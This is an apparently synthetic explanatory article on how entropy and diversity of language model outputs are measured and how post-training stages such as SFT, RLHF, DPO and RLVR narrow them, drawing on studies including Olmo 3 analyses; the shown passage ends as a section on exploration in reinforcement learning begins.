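# How the entropy and diversity of language model outputs affect safety and capability

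## How a model's outputs vary and how the variation is measured

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible continuation, so two people who ask the same model the same question may get different answers. How much the answers differ depends on the model's training and on a few settings that its operator chooses. Some models spread their probability over many answers, while others put nearly all of it on one. Most research on this spread is about whether the first kind of model is better, or safer, than the second.

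Variation in a model's outputs could be useful or harmful. A model has more chances to solve a hard problem in ten attempts if it tries a different approach each time. Reinforcement learning can only reward outputs the model produces, so the model learns little from it when every attempt is the same. But a nurse who asks about a drug dose wants the right answer every time, and a model that refuses a dangerous request 99 times in 100 still complies once.

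Most controlled experiments on output entropy and diversity use open models with roughly 1 to 30 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), because outside researchers can retrain these models and read their output probabilities. Commercial frontier systems are larger and go through more training, so results from the smaller models may not apply to them.

### From probabilities to text

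A model reads and writes in tokens, which are word-pieces that often represent three or four characters (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, 2024). At each step the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one, called the next-token distribution. The simplest way to generate text is to draw one token at random according to these probabilities, add it to the text, compute a new distribution, and repeat until the draw is a special token that marks the end. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) calls this ancestral sampling. Each draw changes the text on which all later draws depend, so one early difference can lead to two very different answers.

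Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. It is minus the sum of p log p over all outcomes, where p is the probability of each outcome, and is zero when one outcome is certain. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The exponential of the entropy is easier to picture because it gives an effective number of choices. For example, four equally likely tokens have an entropy of log 4, or about 1.39 nats, which corresponds to four effective choices.

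Operators usually reshape the distribution before they sample from it. The most common setting is temperature, which divides every logit by a number t. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) explain in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that a temperature below 1 skews the distribution towards the probable tokens. Dividing the logits by t is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/t and rescaling. For example, a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to give 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01. Dividing these by their sum, 0.54, gives new probabilities of about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02.

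| Setting | Probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Effective choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.91, 0.07, 0.02 | 0.35 | 1.4 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.52, 0.28, 0.20 | 1.02 | 2.8 |
| Top-p at 0.9 | 0.78, 0.22, 0 | 0.53 | 1.7 |

The last row shows truncation. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the others and rescales the remaining probabilities. They wanted to avoid the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but together probable enough that sampling occasionally picks one and derails the text. An older method, top-k, keeps a fixed number of tokens, which is a poor fit because hundreds of tokens are reasonable after some words and only one after others. Neither temperature nor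 truncation changes the ranking of the tokens, so a wrong token that the model ranks first stays first at every temperature.

### What training does to the distribution

The settings only reshape a distribution that training has produced, and training runs in stages. Olmo 3 is a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and intermediate versions as well as the finished models. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes all the stages for models of 7 and 32 billion parameters.

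Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts a model's parameters to raise the probability of each token that actually came next in a very large body of text. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on 100 billion tokens of selected material such as mathematics and code, and then, for a shorter stage, on long documents. The resulting base model continues text rather than answering a user. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the base model Llama 3.1 405B the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output continues with the right name, then the governor of Florida, then scraps of legal and calendar text from the web.

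Everything after pretraining counts as post-training, and it usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The training objective is still to predict the next token, but the text now consists of prompts paired with good responses, and the model picks up the format of question and answer. The responses may come from people or from other models. For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons step by step before it answers, at 7 billion parameters, the developers used about 2.3 million worked solutions from just two teacher models, according to Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*

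Preference optimisation works on whole responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Training usually includes a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output distribution moves away from that of a reference model, commonly the model produced by SFT. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of pairs but trains the language model on them directly, without a separate reward model. It increases the probability ratio of the preferred response to the rejected one, compared with the same ratio under the reference model.

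Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human preference with an automatic check, such as whether the final number is right or the program passes its tests. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used algorithm for it, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to one problem, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the algorithm then subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation to give the answer a weight. Suppose two answers out of eight are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes the right answers more probable and the wrong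 ones less. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so GRPO needs some variation within the group. The original version includes a KL penalty, which Olmo 3's developers left out.

All of these post-training stages can narrow the distribution, by an amount that depends on both the data and the method. Measuring that amount requires first deciding what to count.

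### Counting tokens, words and meanings

Token entropy, the quantity in the table above, is the entropy of the next-token distribution at one position. Its average over all positions in text the model itself generates is called policy entropy, which researchers track during reinforcement learning. Token entropy takes little computation because the model already produces the probabilities, but it describes only one position. A high value may mean that the probability is split between two opposite conclusions, or just between "so" and "therefore".

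Whole-answer entropy is the entropy of the distribution over complete answers. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) prove in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* that it equals the expected sum of the token entropies along an answer, provided that stopping counts as an option at every step. The exponential of whole-answer entropy gives an effective number of complete answers, which grows quickly with answer length. A model with 0.80 nats at each of ten steps has 8.0 nats in total, or about 3,000 effective answers. Whole-answer entropy is also exactly the sum of the uncertainty about the answer's length and the uncertainty about its content given that length.

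Long answers accumulate more total entropy than short ones, so most researchers divide by length. Cheng and colleagues compare two ways of doing this. The first divides total entropy by expected length, which weights every token equally. The second computes entropy per token separately for each length and then averages over answers, which weights every answer equally. If a model writes 10-token answers at 1 nat per token half the time and 100-token answers at 0.2 nats per token the other half, the first measure gives about 1.3 effective choices per step and the second about 1.8. When a paper reports "entropy per token" without more detail, the figure could be either measure. Farquhar and colleagues, who average log-probabilities over length themselves, acknowledge that the practice has had some empirical success but has little theoretical justification.

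The remaining measures are computed from a set of finished answers. Lexical diversity is the variety of wording, and its standard measure is the number of distinct n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) divided by the total number. This ratio falls as texts get longer, because more of the words are repeats. Cheng and colleagues point out that instruction-tuned models tend to write longer answers than base models, so a comparison that ignores length makes the tuned model look less varied than it is. Karouzos and colleagues correct for this by dividing the number of distinct n-grams by the number expected from random draws.

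Measures of semantic diversity compare the content of answers, usually with embeddings. A separate network turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and the researcher averages the distance between pairs. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) notes that this average becomes less sensitive as diversity grows. If the answers fall into m equally large groups with nothing in common between groups, the average dissimilarity is 1 − 1/m. Going from two groups to four raises it from 0.5 to 0.75, but going from four to eight raises it only to 0.875.

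The Vendi score of Friedman and Dieng doubles each time instead. To compute it for n answers, one fills an n-by-n table with the similarity of each pair (1 for identical answers, 0 for answers with nothing in common), divides the table by n and takes its eigenvalues. These are never negative and sum to one, so they can be treated as probabilities, and the Vendi score is the exponential of their entropy. The score is 1 when all answers are identical and n when no two have anything in common. The idea comes from ecology, where the exponential of entropy gives the effective number of species in a habitat. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), a recent taxonomy, notes that most measures in the same family can also be read as an effective number of distinct items.

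When answers are neither identical nor completely dissimilar, the Vendi score depends heavily on the similarities the embedding network computes. Ten answers count as about 5.3 distinct answers if every pair has a similarity of 0.5, but as about 1.6 if every pair has a similarity of 0.9.

Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning instead of grading how similar they are. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) proposed it, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it into a way to detect errors. The method samples several answers to one question and groups those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do. The method then adds up the probabilities within each group and computes the entropy over groups. When the probabilities are not available, the share of sampled answers in each group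 can replace them. For example, if six of ten answers name Paris and four name Lyon, the semantic entropy is 0.67 nats, even if all ten are worded differently.

Grouping answers by meaning helps detect mistakes. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, Farquhar and colleagues measured how often a random correct answer received a higher confidence score than a random incorrect one. Semantic entropy scored 0.790 and entropy over word sequences scored 0.691, where guessing would score 0.5. The grouping can be wrong, however. For a question about when a television service was launched, "1998" and "1 October 1998" were put into separate groups, so the entropy score indicated uncertainty where there was hardly any.

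Three sets of ten answers show how far the measures can diverge. The first set contains paraphrases of a single fact, the second contains ten different wrong years in the same sentence ("The treaty was signed in ..."), and the third contains ten good poems about the sea. The entries below follow from the definitions for idealised cases in which each string is sampled once.

| Measure | Ten paraphrases | Ten wrong years | Ten poems |
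|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy over exact strings | 2.30 nats | 2.30 nats | 2.30 nats |
| Lexical diversity | high | low | high |
| Embedding distance, Vendi score | low | low, if the embedding makes little of a changed number | fairly high |
| Semantic entropy | 0 | 2.30 nats | 2.30 nats |

Entropy over exact strings is useless here because it gives the same value in all three cases. Semantic entropy correctly treats the paraphrases as the same answer. Embeddings can miss the wrong years, since sentences that differ in one number can have similar embeddings even when they contradict each other. Some researchers, including Karouzos and colleagues, therefore add a classifier to check for contradictions between answers.

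Lexical and semantic diversity also diverge in real models. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 stories per prompt from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, both before post-training and after its full reasoning post-training. Lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while average embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The trained model used more varied wording to tell more similar stories, so a researcher using only one measure could have reported either a gain or a loss of diversity. Cheng and colleagues controlled for prompt and length and found that fine-tuning nearly triples the correlation between entropy per token and semantic diversity. The same token entropy may therefore not indicate the same variety of content in a base model and a tuned model.

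### Ignorance and variety

In the table of three cases, semantic entropy is the same for ten wrong years and ten good poems, although the answers vary for different reasons. Refining how the answers are grouped would not distinguish the two cases, because in each case the ten answers have ten different meanings.

Statisticians distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which is inherent in the task or the data. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) gives tomorrow's temperature as an example of aleatoric uncertainty, since no amount of training data would let a model predict it with certainty. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) applies the distinction to language. When a model cannot answer a hard question, its distribution flattens over the candidate answers, which reflects epistemic uncertainty.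 Uncertainty is aleatoric when the model has the answer but may still produce several valid responses, because the question is ambiguous or the answer can be phrased correctly in several ways.

For language models, it helps to split aleatoric uncertainty further. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) separates variety, where a clear question has many right answers, from ambiguity, where the answer depends on what the user meant. Its example of variety is a request to name an animal that lives in the desert. If the model lacks the knowledge to answer, the system should abstain or look the answer up. If several answers are right, it can give any of them, and if the question is ambiguous, it should ask the user what they meant.

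A single number such as entropy is not enough to distinguish a model's ignorance from variety among valid answers. If a model asked to name a desert animal gives probability 1/N to each of N animals, each answer has an uncertainty score of log N, which is also the entropy of the whole distribution. With five animals, that is 1.61 nats. If the same model is asked for the birthplace of an obscure painter it has learned nothing about, and it spreads its probability evenly over five towns, the entropy is again 1.61 nats. Any quantity that depends only on the probabilities is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires other information.

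Low entropy is just as hard to interpret. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. They also say that it does not catch errors a model makes consistently, for example because its training data repeated a common misconception. In that case, semantic entropy is near zero even though the model is wrong. On open requests, low entropy may only mean that the model habitually gives the same answer. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) uses prompts such as "Think of a food...", where a model may spread its probability over many foods or may have committed to pizza before it writes the first token. Neither behaviour indicates how much the model has learned about food.

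The terms for uncertainty can also mislead. Formally, epistemic uncertainty is disagreement between different models that would all fit the training data, and aleatoric uncertainty is the spread that remains within a given model. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) concludes from these definitions that semantic entropy, computed from one model, is the aleatoric part. Yet Farquhar and colleagues successfully use semantic entropy to find errors that come from a lack of knowledge. A model that has learned nothing about a question will often give varied answers, so spread within a model is a usable sign that it lacks knowledge when the question has one right answer. On other questions, answers can vary for other reasons.

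To measure how much this matters, Goloburda and colleagues built 539 triplets of questions. Each triplet contains a question with one correct answer, a related question for which any item on a list is correct, and a version of the first question with so much context removed that nobody could answer it without asking for clarification. GPT-5 wrote the rewordings and human annotators checked them. The researchers tested 16 uncertainty measures on GPT-4.1 and four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They scored each measure by discarding the answers it marked as most uncertain and measuring the quality of the rest. A score of 1 means the measure discards wrong answers as well as an oracle would, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

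Semantic entropy scored 0.589 on single-answer questions and 0.429 on questions with several right answers. All 16 measures scored lower on the second type, and the sharpest drop, from 0.611 to 0.262, came when the model stated its own confidence in words. The models were about equally accurate on both types and wrote answers of similar length, so the most likely cause is that probability is spread over several valid answers. *MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024), which introduced a similar question set, had observed this directly. Goloburda and colleagues report its finding that the top answer's probability falls as the number of valid answers grows, while the valid answers' total probability stays about the same. The test covers short factual questions and leaves out reasoning models, so the size of the drop may not transfer to current frontier systems, although the log N argument does not depend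 on the model.

Ambiguous questions can make uncertainty scores too high or too low. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) starts from the concern that ambiguity inflates uncertainty, so that a system flags a sound answer as a probable mistake. The models that Goloburda and colleagues tested showed the reverse. They almost never asked for clarification but picked one reading and answered it consistently, and their uncertainty scores were lower on unanswerable questions than on ordinary questions they got wrong. A comparison in *MAQA* is consistent with this finding, since uncertainty measures lost much more accuracy on questions with several right answers than on ambiguous ones. The direction of the error depends on whether a given model spreads its answers over the possible readings or commits to one. For this reason, *From Answers to Interpretations*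 (2026) argues that answers are a poor place to look for ambiguity. Its method estimates uncertainty from the possible interpretations of the question, before any answer is generated.

When the correct answers are known, there is a simpler way to separate variety from error. Karouzos and colleagues measure semantic diversity across all sampled answers, then across only the correct ones. If diversity falls only in the first measurement, the model is making a narrower range of mistakes, which is not a problem. A fall among the correct answers means the model has lost some of the different ways it could answer correctly.

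## Why post-training narrows outputs

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) found that RLHF made summaries less diverse, both among summaries of one text and across summaries of different texts. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) notes that Kirk et al. found no meaningful difference on instruction following. Later researchers have looked for the cause in the training objective, the habits of the people who rate answers, and the examples used for SFT. The argument about the objective is the most exact, because we can write down the objective's best solution.

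### The best solution under a KL penalty

RLHF trains a model to maximise its average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, where β is a number the developer chooses. The KL divergence is an average over the answers the trained model writes. For each answer it takes the logarithm of the trained model's probability divided by the reference model's probability. The average is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If π(y) is the trained model's probability of answer y, ref(y) the reference model's probability and r(y) the reward, the objective is

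Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / ref(y)]

To find the π that maximises it, define a new distribution

π*(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log π*(y) − β log ref(y) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective cancels the reference terms and leaves β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. Since β log Z does not depend on π, the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*. The best possible model therefore gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β). DPO has the same optimum.

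*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) shows that the KL penalty also splits into two parts. Subtracting β times the KL divergence is the same as adding β times the entropy of π and β times the average of log ref(y). The first part is an entropy bonus, and the second favours text that is probable under the reference model. The standard objective therefore already rewards some spread. But β controls both parts, so a developer who lowers it to give the reward more weight also shrinks the entropy bonus.

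### From 60% of raters to 98% of answers

In RLHF, the rewards come from a model of human comparisons, usually the Bradley-Terry model, in which the odds that a rater prefers A to B are exp(r(A) − r(B)). If 60% of raters prefer A, the odds are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and the reward gap is log 1.5, about 0.41. Suppose the reference model gives A and B equal probability. At the optimum, the trained model's odds of giving A over B are exp(0.41/β), or 1.5^(1/β). With β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5^10, or about 58, so the trained model gives A about 98% of the time. The effective number of answers falls from 2 to about 1.09.

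Slocum and colleagues prove the general version of this result and report that developers typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1. The table shows the optimal share of A for majorities of several sizes, again with a reference model that is evenly split.

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | almost 100% |

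Only β = 1 reproduces the raters' proportions, but a value that high also keeps the model close to the reference and leaves the reward little influence. Slocum and colleagues therefore give the entropy term its own coefficient, a change covered later with the other modified objectives.

Whether the amplification is a fault depends on why the raters disagreed. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37% disagreement rate between raters in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of comparisons, and much of that is probably random error. If A is better and 40% of the raters made a mistake, a model that gives A 98% of the time has usefully removed the noise, as a majority vote would. In other cases, the minority answer is worth keeping. Slocum and colleagues describe a hard geometry problem where 60% of the preferred samples use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates. If only coordinates lead to the solution,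 the trained model may keep trying the classical approach and failing. The reward gap is 0.41 in both cases, so the objective treats an error and a useful alternative the same way.

### Does the target have a single peak?

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that the narrowing comes from the objective itself. It treats reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as an attempt to match a target distribution, π*, and argues that under common settings π* puts most of its probability on one region of high reward. A better optimisation algorithm would then match this narrow distribution more accurately.

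Their argument rests partly on the exponential effect already described. When β is 0.001, their example of weak regularisation, a reward advantage of just 0.01 makes an answer exp(10), or about 22,000, times more probable than a rival that started out equally probable. They add that a plain entropy bonus has the same problem.

Equal rewards are normal in RLVR because every correct answer gets the same score. When two answers have the same reward, the factor exp(reward/β) is the same for both, so the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was in the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives a standard proof 30% of the time, an unusual but valid proof 0.3% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. With a reward of 1 for valid proofs, 0 for wrong answers, and β at 0.1, wrong answers almost disappear, the standard proof rises to 99%, and the unusual one rises to 1%. Lowering β further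 removes the few remaining errors but leaves the ratio between the proofs at 100 to 1.

This second effect depends on the reference model. When rewards are tied, the optimum would have two equal peaks if the reference model had produced both proofs equally often. The outcome GX-Chen and colleagues describe is therefore common but not inevitable.

Every answer with some probability under the reference model keeps some at the optimum, because the factor exp(reward/β) is never zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains an error-generating model against an error-detecting one, and uses a KL penalty and an entropy bonus partly to avoid mode collapse. How much probability an answer keeps varies widely. In the 60/40 example, answer B appears about once in 59 samples, so a user who draws 16 samples has a 24% chance of seeing it. With an 80/20 split,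 B appears about once in a million samples. If A and B are single tokens, top-p sampling at 0.95 removes B completely in both cases.

Real training may also miss the optimum. Calculating the KL divergence over all possible answers takes too much computation, so developers estimate it from samples. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found that only one of four common estimation methods gives an unbiased gradient, meaning its updates point in the right direction on average. GRPO uses one of the biased methods and does not optimise the stated objective. With another method, the penalty's gradient averages to zero, so in theory it has the same effect as no penalty.

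Some developers, including those of Olmo 3, leave the penalty out. The objective is then just the average reward, and any mixture of correct answers scores equally well. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) argues that training still drifts towards a single correct answer. In the paper's simplified model, which chooses directly among outcomes and follows the exact gradient, the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities of outcomes i and j changes at the rate p(i)a(i) − p(j)a(j). Here p is an outcome's probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average reward. Because the probability multiplies the advantage, the more common of two equally good answers gains faster.

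For example, if right answers A and B start with probabilities of 30% and 20%, and a single wrong answer starts at 50%, the equations give about 83% for A and 17% for B when the wrong answer has fallen just below 1%. The ratio of A to B grows from 1.5 to about 5, although their rewards were always equal. Sinha and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty only opposes this drift and has to be tuned carefully. Their model is much simpler than real training, in which a network's parameters affect all its outputs at once and training stops after a limited number of steps. How entropy behaves during actual RLVR runs is a separate, mostly empirical question.

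### Raters prefer familiar text

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the narrowing to the raters whose preferences shape the reward. Psychologists have long found that people like familiar things and tend to believe statements that are easy to process. If raters bring these habits to their work, they will favour conventional answers even when a more unusual one is just as good. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias.

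One study tested whether raters prefer typical answers, using HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The study compared 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness rating, and measured how typical each answer was by its log-probability per token under a base model. More typical answers received higher helpfulness ratings. The fitted weight on typicality, α, was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5.

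If the raters' bias adds a term α log ref(y) to the reward, the optimum becomes proportional to ref(y) raised to the power 1 + α/β, times exp(true reward/β). Among answers of equal true quality, this has the same effect as lowering the reference model's temperature, applied to whole answers instead of single tokens. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the power is 6.7, which corresponds to a temperature of about 0.15. Two equally good jokes with reference probabilities of 60% and 40% would end up at about 94% and 6%, whereas without the bias their probabilities would not change. The bias therefore narrows outputs even among equally good answers. A more accurate reward model would not help, because it would also learn the raters' bias more accurately.

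The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Zhang and colleagues measured α with log-probability per token, but the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so the figure of 6.7 is only an illustration. Also, even in pairs matched on correctness, the more probable answer may be better organised or easier to follow, so some of what the study counts as bias may be a reasonable judgement of quality.

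### Where Olmo 3 lost its diversity

These arguments all concern preference optimisation or reinforcement learning, so they don't explain what happens during SFT. Karouzos and colleagues measured each stage separately in 13 released versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, all from the same base model. The Think models learn to reason step by step before answering, and the Instruct models answer directly. Both lines go through SFT, DPO and then RLVR. Six other models, called RL-Zero, go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

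The researchers drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks covering summarisation, code, reasoning, instruction following, stories and questions about values. They sampled all models at a temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.95, and removed the reasoning text before measuring diversity. The table gives the average change in semantic diversity (embedding distance between answers) at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

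| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of the Think line's loss of diversity came at SFT, which used examples from just two teacher models. Karouzos and colleagues explain that SFT fits the model to the distribution of its training answers, and that answers from two related teachers occupy a small part of what the base model could produce. The Instruct line used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. It started from the finished Think SFT model, so its SFT stage restored a median of 40% of the diversity that Think had lost. DPO then reduced diversity much more in Instruct than in Think, probably because Think had so little left.

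The stage that reduces diversity most therefore varies with the data, and it would be a mistake to attribute the whole loss to one algorithm. However, the study cannot show that the number of teachers explains the difference, because the two SFT datasets also differ in their prompts and in whether they contain reasoning, and nobody trained a version that changed only that number. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that data affects when diversity falls but not how low it ends up, since both lines finish at about the same level, but two lines that share an SFT stage are weak evidence that diversity generally falls to a common level.

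RL-Zero models may have kept 93% of the base model's diversity, even without a KL penalty, partly because training changed them little on some tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, they scored between 50% and 61%, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. On the same problems, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's diversity from the Instruct line, its largest loss there after SFT. The type of reward also made a difference. RL-Zero models trained to follow instructions kept 99% of base diversity on average, while those trained on code, where a program either passes its tests or fails, kept 88%.

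Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering made the Think models' answers more alike. They gave the models an empty reasoning section so that they would answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and by 32 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, but diversity barely changed at all three stages. The largest exception was story writing, where diversity rose by 0.046, a small part of the 0.34 lost since the base model. The narrowing therefore comes from the model's learned parameters, not the reasoning format. The researchers also conclude that changes at inference time alone cannot solve the problem, but this test does not establish that. Zhang and colleagues recovered about two thirds of a base model's diversity in creative writing by asking for several answers with their probabilities, a technique covered in a later section.

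### Removed errors and lost solutions

Post-training can reduce diversity by removing wrong answers or by removing some of the correct ones. Karouzos and colleagues separated these effects by comparing the diversity of all answers with that of correct answers on six tasks with checkable answers. When they counted only correct answers, 83% of the diversity loss remained on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows format instructions, and 57% to 64% remained on mathematics. On the programming benchmarks, 38% remained on MBPP and under 10% on HumanEval.

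The loss behind these shares is sometimes small in absolute terms. By the Vendi score, the base model's correct answers were equivalent to about 1.7 distinct answers, compared with 1.3 to 1.6 for the post-trained models on most tasks. This comparison slightly understates the difference because the score can rise higher when there are more answers, and the post-trained models had more correct ones (about 15 out of 16 on GSM8K, compared with about 8.5 for the base model). For code, the result also depends on the measure. Embeddings suggest little real narrowing on HumanEval, but when the researchers compared the syntax of correct programs, they found that Think's solutions were structurally similar to one another.

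Narrowing affects majority voting, in which a system samples several answers and returns the most common one. With 16 samples on GSM8K, voting added 24 points to the base model's accuracy and 22 to 26 points to that of the RL-Zero models, but only 0.4 points to Think's. Much of this difference arises because Think already scored 93% with a single answer and could gain at most 7 points. The base model reached only about 80% with 16 votes.

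Gains from voting are more informative when the models compared are equally accurate. On a set of algebra problems, an RL-Zero model trained on mathematics and the Think model with its reasoning suppressed were both right about 49% of the time. Voting added 15 points for RL-Zero and 7 for Think. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to RL-Zero having twice as much diversity among its correct answers. That diversity may be only an indirect cause, since voting counts final answers and ignores differences in how they were derived. Voting helps only when a model's final answers vary within a problem. If a model is right 60% of the time on every problem and its errors are scattered, the vote will nearly always be right. Voting changes nothing for a model with the same average accuracy that is always right on 60% of the problems and always wrong on the rest.

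Voting can also make results worse. It lowered every model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that many people answer with a popular misconception, because the most common answer was often the misconception.

### Fewer choices per step, and longer answers

In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) attribute the lack of variety in aligned models to probability becoming more concentrated as the models write. They measure this with the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next steps during generation, and describe alignment as shrinking the range of continuations open to the model.

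Counting the choices at each step leaves out answer length, and a model with fewer choices per step may still have many possible answers if its answers are longer. *Preference Alignment Improves Information Conveyance in Language Models*, by Cheng, Tian and Xu, accounts for length with canopy entropy. Generation is treated as a tree that branches at every token, and the canopy is the set of all complete answers. Canopy entropy is therefore the whole-answer entropy described earlier, with length included. If a model's longer answers are mostly padding, its entropy per token falls as length rises. Cheng and colleagues found that aligned models consistently have a stronger positive correlation between length and entropy per token, even where total entropy has gone down, so the extra text in their longer answers tends to contain more real choices. They conclude that alignment reorganises uncertainty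 and does not just reduce it.

This changes how one should read a low entropy figure, but a model with lower total entropy still has a smaller effective number of answers. A correlation describes only where the uncertainty lies. Karouzos and colleagues found that length did not account for the order of the models in their Olmo 3 results either.

### Models that vary too much

Fine-tuned models can also be more varied than the people they imitate. Skobelev and colleagues measure this with the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. They divide the model's collision probability by the target population's, and the ratio is above 1 if the model's answers vary too little and below 1 if they vary too much. For example, if people split 60/40 between two answers, two people's answers match 52% of the time. If a model splits 98/2, two of its answers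 match about 96% of the time, so the ratio is about 1.8.

Four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 4 billion parameters were compared with people on three large social surveys, using the ratio of the effective number of human answers to the effective number of model answers. Before further training, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so the usual complaint that models are too narrow held for most of them. On programming problems, where the comparison was with accepted human solutions and used a graded measure of similarity instead of exact matches, the initial ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. At 0.74, a model's programs were about a third more varied than the human ones. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on human answers moved the ratios towards 1 on both the surveys and the code, lowering those above 1 and raising those below it.

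Skobelev and colleagues show mathematically why the error can go in either direction. Training on a limited sample introduces random variation between runs and a systematic bias, and both raise the expected ratio. A third term depends on how the bias aligns with the target distribution, and it can be negative and large enough to outweigh the other two. This can happen when the starting model spreads its probability over answers that people rarely give. The researchers confirmed both directions on artificial languages with known probabilities, training 100 small models at each of 100 sample sizes.

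They also prove that the gap between the model's and the target's collision probabilities is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model. A divergence of 0.01 nats limits the gap to 0.1, so a model that fits its target closely must have nearly the right diversity. This bound is useful for short answers such as survey responses, but it weakens quickly for long ones because the divergence adds up over tokens. At 0.01 nats per token, a 100-token answer has a divergence of 1 nat, so the bound is 1, which any two probabilities satisfy.

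These results fit the Olmo 3 findings, because in both studies SFT moved the model towards the diversity of its training answers. That diversity was low when the answers came from two teacher models and higher when they came from thousands of survey respondents. More and broader examples can therefore correct the narrowing that SFT causes. As Skobelev and colleagues acknowledge, more data does not correct the narrowing from preference optimisation, because extra comparisons only give a better estimate of the 60/40 split. With β at 0.1, the optimal model still gives the majority answer 98% of the time, even if the 60% majority is measured perfectly.

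## Entropy and exploration in reinforcement learning

Narrowing a model's outputs early in a training run may leave too little variation to learn from later, even when the reward only checks whether an answer is correct and the narrowing moves probability towards right answers. The argument for preserving entropy is that learning needs varied attempts at a problem, but reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes attempts more alike by making successful ones more likely, and learning then stalls.

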